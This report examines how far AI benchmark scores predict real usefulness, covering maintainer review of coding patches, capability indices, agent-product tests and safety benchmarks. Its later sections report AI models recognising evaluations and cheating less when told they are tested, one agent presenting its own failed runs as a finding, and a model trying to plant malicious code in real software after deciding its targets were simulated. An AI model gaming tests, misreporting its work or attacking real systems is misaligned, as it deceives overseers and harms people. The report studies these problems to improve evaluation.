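Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR measured how often they would reject good work. It mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

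After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. These differences imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have accepted its work on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even allowing for maintainers' inconsistency, but the adjusted averages give a share closer to four in ten.

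The adjustment is based on only 47 human fixes, and METR's standard error doesn't include the uncertainty from this small sample. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would then be between about 16 and 30 points, so there is little doubt that it exists.

Maintainers rejected some patches for style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking another part of the project or not properly resolving the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that basic functional errors made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

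The reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without resolving the issue. Claude Opus 4 did better on the tests, but most of the improvement came from working patches that maintainers still rejected for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

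### Limits of the METR study

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a reviewer and submits a better version. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems its maintainers found. The study therefore doesn't measure how useful a model is to a programmer who works with it and corrects it. Other conditions favoured the models. METR told reviewers that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them to overlook missing tests, which a real project might require.

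The adjusted gap also varied widely between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, it's impossible to tell from the data whether its larger gap reflects the project's high standards or the reviewer's own.

The evidence that the gap was growing is much weaker than the evidence that it existed. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. For scikit-learn, the adjusted acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

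METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
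| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The right-hand column helps to explain why the essay *Are LLMs not getting better?* concluded from METR's data that models' programming ability had been flat for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion. METR warns that the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the estimates rely on extrapolation, and it draws no firm conclusion about the trend. Joel Becker, who worked on the study, wrote on X that capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes fast. He may be right that models will soon reach any fixed standard of mergeable code, but test scores are rising too, so a benchmark could continue to overstate usefulness while both improve.

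### How the errors combine

OpenAI mostly found tests that reject good work, and METR mostly found tests that accept bad work. The grader gap from the first section is the difference between the two:

grader gap = share of tasks wrongly passed − share of tasks wrongly failed

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a model passes 60. Maintainers would reject 25 of those 60 patches but accept 8 of the 40 that failed, so they would accept 43 in total (60 − 25 + 8), 17 fewer than the score suggests. If someone fixed only the tests that are too strict, the score would rise to 68 while the number of acceptable patches stayed at 43, widening the gap to 25. The benchmark would then be fairer to the model but less accurate as a measure of how much of its work a project could use.

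METR looked for unfair failures among the 31 patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found valid work on only one. That rate is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI examined the tasks most likely to have unfair tests, whereas METR's patches came from a pilot and a later check, mostly as by-products of the main study. METR's sample of 27 issues is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. Finally, OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether a particular patch was acceptable, and a patch can fail an unfair test and still be bad.

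*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) calls functional correctness, as measured by these tests, a necessary first step in judging a patch, but not enough on its own. That rule is sensible where the tests are sound, but in the pylint task a patch could be correct without passing them.

### Evidence on models from late 2026

The newest model METR tested was more than a year old by December 2026, and no one appears to have repeated the study with maintainers reviewing each patch from current models. The closest substitutes are newer benchmarks that grade code quality as well as behaviour.

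*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what would make them reject a change. For some complex tasks, a language model adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, which avoids the pylint problem of tests that expect particular names.

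In one FrontierCode task, the agent must send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if a developer later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, each of those warnings will be split between two places. The maintainer's criteria rule this out, so the patch scores zero.

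Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A patch that meets every blocking criterion earns a weighted score for quality, and any other patch earns zero, so these scores are not acceptance rates. The share of patches that meet every blocking criterion is at least as high as the score. The benchmark also lacks a human baseline like METR's. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers found faults in the original. Human contributors might therefore score well below 100% too.

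Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* comes closer to METR's comparison because it scores the same patches with and without counting code quality. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 61.8% of tasks by the tests alone and 39.3% when quality counted. GPT-6 Astra went from 60% to 36.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1 from 57.9% to 34.7%. These drops of 22 to 23 points are close to METR's 24.2, but this may be a coincidence, since the tasks are different and language models rather than maintainers judge the quality.

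Those judgements can change a lot with the method. In early July, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests (56.8% against 46.5%) but lower once quality counted (15.9% against 29.1%). Three weeks later, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported new results using two judge models instead of one, three runs per model and a larger set of tasks. With quality included, GPT-5.5 now scored 29.5% and Fable 5 scored 34.7%. Fable 5's lead had fallen from 13 points to 5, so much of the original lead may have come from the method Snorkel first used.

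Both benchmarks give the agent a task prepared in advance. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a simulated company where agents had to gather requirements from colleagues. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments.

*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers on live projects merged 73.5% of the agent-written pull requests it studied, all of which reorganised existing code. That is far above METR's raw acceptance rate, but the people using the agents could choose which tasks to give them. Many of the merged changes also triggered new warnings from an automatic code checker.

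Faults also turn up after a merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents with 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agent changes would. Of the fixes to agents' merged changes, 69.6% came from the same agent that wrote the change. Agents and people may have taken on different kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't prove that an agent would have done worse on the same task.

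## How far benchmark scores still predict useful performance

Although SWE-bench Verified scores overstated how much usable code the models wrote, they could still have shown correctly which model wrote the best code. People use benchmark scores to support three different claims:

- a level, such as "this model handles 80% of refund requests correctly"
- a ranking, such as "this model is better than that one"
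- a forecast for one product, such as "our support assistant will resolve more complaints if we switch models"

A benchmark can get the ranking right while getting every level wrong. Suppose that a model's score is its true quality *q*, plus an error *c* that is the same for all models, plus an error *e* that is particular to that model. The difference between models A and B is then

score(A) − score(B) = [*q*(A) − *q*(B)] + [*e*(A) − *e*(B)]

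and *c* has dropped out. If lenient tests add 20 points to every score, every level is 20 points too high, but the order of the models is still right. The order goes wrong only if the particular errors favour the weaker model by more than the real difference in quality. A forecast requires more than a correct ranking, because the difference between the models also has to carry over to new requests and a different harness.

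### The same leader at very different levels

Claude Fable 5 led two tests of realistic work in mid-2026. In AA-Briefcase, models must sort through thousands of messy files, balance stakeholders' competing demands and produce a finished piece of work. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, reported that Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on the grading criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, and people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

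Someone choosing among these models would have picked Fable 5 from either test, but the tests gave different estimates of how much work could be handed over, 3% on one and 15.8% on the other. Neither figure is much use for predicting performance on a different kind of work. Absolute scores also go out of date quickly. When the Remote Labor Index first came out, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, though part of the rise since then may come from the stronger harnesses in the July tests.

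### Hardt's case for benchmarks

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) defends benchmarks but accepts that they have many faults. They can narrow research, reward gaming and encourage researchers to exploit quirks in the data, and their results often transfer poorly to the real world. Quanta Magazine describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair.

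Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because the field advanced even though its researchers ignored statistical theory's advice about test sets. The theory says to restrict access to the test set, because researchers who keep whatever changes raise the test score gradually select for luck. Machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets online and competed over small improvements for years, which in theory should have made the results worthless.

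He answers that a benchmark's main scientific product is a ranking of models, rather than an evaluation of any one of them. This would explain a lot, because a field can make progress on rankings alone. A researcher choosing between two neural network designs needs to know only which is better, so it does no harm if both scores are ten points too high.

The new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built is good evidence for this view. Image classifiers that researchers had refined for years on the public test lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs, so the old scores were badly inflated. The classifiers' ranking stayed almost the same, however, and gains on the old test corresponded to slightly larger gains on the new one, which suggests the progress was real. This was a fairly easy trial, though, because the researchers imitated the original procedure for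 collecting photographs. It shows that rankings can hold on new photographs of the same kind, but a company needs stronger evidence when it puts a classifier into a product.

### Why language models are harder to rank

Most ImageNet competitors trained on the same public images. Language-model developers each choose their own training data and rarely disclose it, and benchmarks influence their choices. In the equation above, the particular errors *e* can therefore be large and differ between models. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from first to last of four models when researchers counted its answers to leaked questions as wrong, a kind of reversal that did not happen on ImageNet.

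Changing the grader can also change how models rank. In METR's study, GPT-5 had the second-longest time horizon of the five models based on the tests, but tied for last based on the maintainers' decisions.

Language models also have to do many different tasks, so ranking them overall requires combining results from several benchmarks. The developer site daily.dev, in a summary of Hardt's preface, connects this problem to social choice theory, which studies how to turn many voters' preferences into one decision. Suppose three benchmarks rank three models as A, B, C; then B, C, A; then C, A, B. Model A beats B on two of the three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so a majority vote produces no winner. Averaging the scores does produce one, but the result depends on which benchmarks are included and how they are weighted.

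Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which Anthropic and OpenAI released two days apart in September 2026, were probably so close that the choice of tests decided which ranked first. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reported that Fable 5.1 led on Artificial Analysis's top two indices, while OpenAI's own charts showed Astra ahead almost everywhere else. According to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), the widely repeated score of 66 to 61 in Anthropic's favour came from an outdated version of the leading independent index, and the models tied at 53 on the current version. Astra ranked first on the research group Epoch AI's own index.

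### What a combined index measures

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, partly because many tasks draw on the same skills, such as following instructions and keeping track of a long argument. Training a larger model or using better data also tends to improve many skills at once. Another possible reason is that developers optimise for the same popular benchmarks. All three would make scores rise together, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that a model has a general ability that will carry over to a product.

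The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the correlation to place models on a single scale. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from a large table of scores, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

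Raw score gains can mislead because benchmarks have different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A company that looked only at ARC-AGI would think the advance was much bigger.

The index doesn't measure an absolute level of capability. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score means something only in comparison with others. Even the distances between scores depend on the statistical model, an objection that *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes by comparing the index to IQ. The index is more useful for tracking the whole field over years, as individual benchmarks become too easy and drop out. In November 2026, for example, Claude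 Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

The index also inherits faults from the benchmarks it combines. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index may overestimate models whose developers tuned them to benchmarks, and that a specialised model can get a low score even if it excels in its own field. Epoch reduces the effect of flattering results from developers by adding results from its own tests and independent leaderboards, but more data can't remove a flaw that many benchmarks share. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October and found one that passed, three that were flawed and four without enough information for a verdict.

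Small leads on Epoch's index deserve little weight. After Astra's release, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Epoch refits the index as new results come in, and by late October this had raised Fable 5.1 to 166, a change as large as Astra's original lead.

A single score also hides differences that matter to a buyer. Lee reports that Astra led in mathematics, with 170, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Similarly, in November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra led overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields but was poor at software engineering. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this problem by scoring each model on four abilities instead of one.

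Such reversals can occur even when benchmarks are very highly correlated. Suppose that overall capability across several years of models has a standard deviation of 15 points, and that a model's skill in any one field differs from its overall capability by a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between two fields is then 15² / (15² + 3²), or 0.96. But buyers usually choose among the current leaders. If overall capability among those models has a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation drops to 3² / (3² + 3²), or 0.5. An index can therefore be very good for distinguishing a 2024 model from a 2026 one but not much help in choosing between two models released in the same month.

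### The top models on Epoch's own work

Epoch has also tested models on the work its staff do, from drafting short research articles to designing graphics, and judged them by the standard it expects of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first in the October 2026 round, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Both were at or near the top of the index at the time, so the index would have been a reasonable guide to which models to try.

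The score would have been a poor guide to whether Epoch could hand over the work. Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader who trusted the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion, no matter how many of the other criteria it met.

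Finished work has to meet every important criterion, so the share of criteria a model meets is a misleading measure of progress. If a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one independently 95% of the time, it will meet all 20 on only 36% of attempts. For the same reason, usefulness can rise abruptly once a model becomes reliable enough. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

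The newest models did not change the overall verdict. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the employee standard. Epoch is one small research organisation, so a company with simpler work might have judged the same models differently.

### What an overall rank hides

Models with similar overall scores can fail in very different ways. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Small differences between these rates would mean little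 because the effort settings differ, but the gap between 59% and 4% is large.

The 59% is a share of the questions Astra failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. It declined to answer the other 41%. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 59%, while another answers 50 correctly and has a guessing rate of 4%. The first gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, while the second gives 2 wrong answers and declines 48 times. The first is more accurate, but the second is better for any company that considers a wrong answer at least half as bad as a right answer is good. An assistant that explains medicines should therefore probably use a different model from one that suggests pet names.

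Averages can also hide the size of errors. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition 20 times. Each attempt had to produce a program that estimated the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. Eight attempts were about as accurate as the mid-ranked human entries in the original competition. Three programs failed to run, and two ran without crashing but had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. Those failures are easy to notice, but another program was off by about three standard deviations, a large error that a hurried user might accept. Codex 5.2 is now an old model, so these failure rates shouldn't be applied to current ones, but a pass rate would hide such differences in error size for any model.

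### AlphaEval's test of complete products

The evidence so far mostly compares models, but a company needs a ranking of complete systems on its own kind of work. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, came closer to that with 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their business. They spent about a month with each company working out what it wanted, and kept much of the vagueness of the original requests. They then ran six models in four commercial agent products, in 14 of the 24 possible combinations. These are the average scores out of 100:

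| Model | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.41 | 53.45 | 61.31 | 61.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.47 | 47.59 | 54.91 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.78 | not tested | 49.92 | not tested |
| GLM-5 | 48.70 | 49.85 | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.90 | 43.09 | not tested | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.89 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

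Opus 4.6 came first in every product that ran more than one model, though its score varied by 11 points between products. The order of the other models changed between products. GPT-5.2 came last of six models in Claude Code, 11 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, but beat Gemini 3 Pro by 5 points in GitHub Copilot.

Even the leader's advantage didn't hold for every kind of work. In Codex, Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 by 6 points overall but lost to it by 17 points on finance and investment (46.0 to 62.8). An investment firm that used Codex and chose between the two by overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on finance and investment.

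Average scores also ranged from 62.0 for technology research to 30.0 for human resources. One human-resources task gives the agent 24 CVs and asks it to select six people. The grader compares these with the people the company chose to interview. If the company also chose six, picking names at random would score about 25 on average. A low score could mean that the agents are bad judges of candidates, or that the company's choices depended on preferences it hadn't written down. The agent would be of little use to that company either way.

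AlphaEval is small, with only 11 tasks in three of its six fields, and its scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Its margins of error are also too narrow. Lu and colleagues ran the top combination three times and report a 95% confidence interval of 1.83 points either side of the average, but 1.83 is the standard deviation of the runs. The usual formula for three runs gives about 4.5 points. The 11-point gap between Claude Code and Codex is probably still real, but the 3-point gap between Claude Code and GitHub Copilot could easily be due to chance.

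Opus 4.6 also judged many of the tasks and may have rated its own work too highly. That can't fully explain its lead, because it scored highest in procurement, where software checked the answers.

### From a ranking to a forecast

Epoch's formula can help explain why a better model may barely improve a product. We can treat the product's live requests as one more benchmark, with its own difficulty *D* and slope *α*. Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.2 scored 174. If the product has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 130, the newer model should raise its success rate from 97.3% to 98.8%. If the difficulty is 170 instead, the same upgrade should raise it from 40% to 60%.

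In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives his impression that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one user's opinion rather than a measurement, but it matches what the formula predicts for products whose requests are mostly easy.

No public index includes the difficulty of a particular shop's requests, but the shop can estimate it by running a few models of known capability on its own cases. Suppose a model with an index of 150 handles 60% of them and a model with an index of 160 handles 75%. Fitting the formula to those results gives a slope of about 0.07 and a difficulty of about 144, which implies a success rate of 89% for a new model with an index of 174. With 200 cases per model, sampling error alone widens that estimate to a range of about 77%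 to 95%. The calculation also assumes that the new model suits the shop's harness as well as the old ones did, and GPT-5.2's score in AlphaEval moved by 15 points when only the harness changed. The shop would learn more by running the new model on the same 200 cases.

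## Why safety, governance and domain-specific quality lack standard metrics

A shop can test a new model on 200 stored refund cases because its staff can say whether each refund was right. They would find it much harder to say whether the assistant is safe, whether the company supervises it properly, or whether its advice about a rash is any good. People often complain that these qualities have no standard metrics, but that complaint runs three different problems together:

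- nobody has built a benchmark
- several benchmarks exist, and they disagree
- a widely used benchmark exists, but nobody has agreed on a pass mark

Benchmarks differ in how they measure hallucination, in which a model states false information as fact. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, covers two leaderboards that publish a "hallucination rate". DeepSeek V3.2 has a rate of 82% on AA-Omniscience, while an experimental version of the same model has a rate of 5.3% on a leaderboard run by the company Vectara. Vectara counts how often a model adds false information when it summarises a supplied news article. AA-Omniscience, the test behind the guessing rates in the previous section, gives the model no text to work from. Both measurements are reasonable, and a law firm that wants summaries of witness statements should look at Vectara's. But a contract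 that required "a hallucination rate below 10%" would be meaningless unless it named the test.

### Why harm is hard to score

The same output can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. A hospital pharmacist may need to know the lethal dose of a common painkiller, but someone thinking of suicide may ask the same question. A benchmark's grader sees only the prompt and the reply, so the benchmark's writers have to decide in advance who is asking.

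Fairness depends on context too. The AI Index notes that a fairness metric for a hiring tool may not apply to clinical diagnosis. A recruiter might check whether a tool shortlists equal shares of men and women. But breast cancer is far more common in women, so a tool that diagnosed it equally often in men and women would be inaccurate. A hospital should instead compare the share of real cases the tool misses in each group.

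Severe failures can also be too rare to affect an average. Suppose an assistant encourages self-harm in one of every 50,000 replies. A test of 1,000 ordinary prompts has a 98% chance of containing no such reply, and if one turns up, the model still scores 99.9%. A service that sends a million replies a day would produce about 20 of them daily. A tester would need about 150,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Safety testers therefore pick dangerous prompts, which expose failures much faster. The failure rate they measure is a poor estimate of the rate in live traffic, because it depends on how many dangerous prompts they chose to include.

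As the earlier example of extremal Goodhart showed, a model that refuses too much can score well on a test that counts only refusals of dangerous requests. Adding safe requests to the test exposes this, but someone then has to weigh one kind of error against the other. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous. Model A refuses 99% of the dangerous requests and 10% of the safe ones, while model B refuses 95% and 1%. On average, A answers 0.5 dangerous requests and refuses about 10,000 safe ones, while B answers 2.5 and refuses about 1,000. Choosing A therefore prevents two dangerous answers but adds about 9,000 needless refusals, which is clearly worthwhile if the dangerous requests are about nerve agents but not if they are for crude jokes. A benchmark can report both error rates, but no single weighting of them suits every operator.

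### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers have built many safety benchmarks, but some mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safetywashing* using models that are now very old, though their method would work on any set of scores.

Ren and colleagues started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those scores that varied most between models. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then set every safety metric so that higher meant safer, ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse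 order.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | knowing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | not relying on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | not seeking power in text games | −46.1% |
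| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench therefore tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark did. A developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". On sycophancy, however, more capable models did worse. This difference may arise because ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what people consider wrong, while the sycophancy test measures what the model tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring a benchmark's correlation with capability.

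A benchmark's scoring formula can matter as much as its questions. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. A common metric, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. In a simplified example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24, although its calibration is perfect. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence scores 0.10, which is better despite its overconfidence because the model is more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a metric that isolates calibration error had only 20.1%.

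A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful to a buyer. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, customers will hear fewer of them, whatever the cause. But the correlation undermines a developer's claim to have done something for safety beyond making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety well. The lower figures are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 33.2% is compatible with a true value from about −6% to 64%.

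Benchmarks can be misused even when they are well documented. BBQ includes a second set of questions in which the text states the answer outright, and presents it as a check on the ambiguous questions. Scores on this second set had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind reported them as a safety metric.

### AILuminate's attempt at a standard

MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs widely used tests of computer hardware, has made a serious attempt at a common safety standard. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) tests how chat systems respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice, and gives each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

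AILuminate has the pass marks that most safety benchmarks lack, but most of them are relative. An Excellent system must give acceptable responses at least 99.9% of the time. The other grades depend on how a system's violation rate compares with that of a reference built from small open models. A system is Very Good if its rate is less than half the reference's, Good if it is between half and one and a half times the reference's, Fair up to three times and Poor beyond that. For example, a system with a violation rate of 0.8% is Very Good if the reference's rate is 2%. If MLCommons switched to a better reference with a rate of 0.5%, the same system would be Fair. Relative grades are useful for comparing products on sale at the same time, but a school can't use them to decide whether 0.8% is acceptable for its pupils.

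Building the benchmark also took a lot of work. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how the team behind a 2024 prototype listed the ways it could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing those problems for AILuminate. Many more problems emerged over the following months, and some had no known fix.

A grade also depends on how hard the tester tries to make the system fail. According to the AI Index, several leading models were rated Good or Very Good on AILuminate under ordinary use. Every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An internal tool for 50 trusted employees and a public chatbot face different amounts of deliberate abuse, so they may need different grades.

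Developers rarely report results on shared safety benchmarks. The AI Index checked seven prominent models against nine benchmarks of safety and responsible behaviour, and most of the entries were empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. By contrast, almost all leading developers reported results on well-known capability benchmarks. Developers do test safety internally, but outsiders can seldom compare the results. Safety therefore lacks standard metrics less because benchmarks are scarce than because developers have not agreed to use the same ones.

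Combining the existing scores into one number wouldn't help much either. The AI Index cites recent studies in which training for better privacy made models less fair, and training for more safety made them less accurate. It also reports that no framework exists for handling these trade-offs, so any combined score would depend on arbitrary weights.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety score is also less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a system behaves as its developers intend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had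 gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

Recognising a test can change what a model does, but it doesn't always. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher placed models in a programming environment that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the researcher added a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line only lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one environment and one sentence. Still, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make a cheating test nearly useless as a forecast if the model recognised it.

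OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models behaved safely less often in the evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but models did substantially better when told the correct objective of the evaluation and substantially worse when told a wrong one. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might, for instance, push past a warning that it would respect in production.

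The two results may be compatible because the sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour revealed both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour, which is close to naming the correct objective. If so, evaluators can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed number of points from every safety score, because recognition can raise or lower a score depending on what the model infers about the test.

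Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated, because otherwise a model could excuse any failure by calling it fictional.

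### Tests built from real conversations

Building a test from real requests makes it harder for a model to recognise as a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. A model-based grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model used. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same grader on live conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

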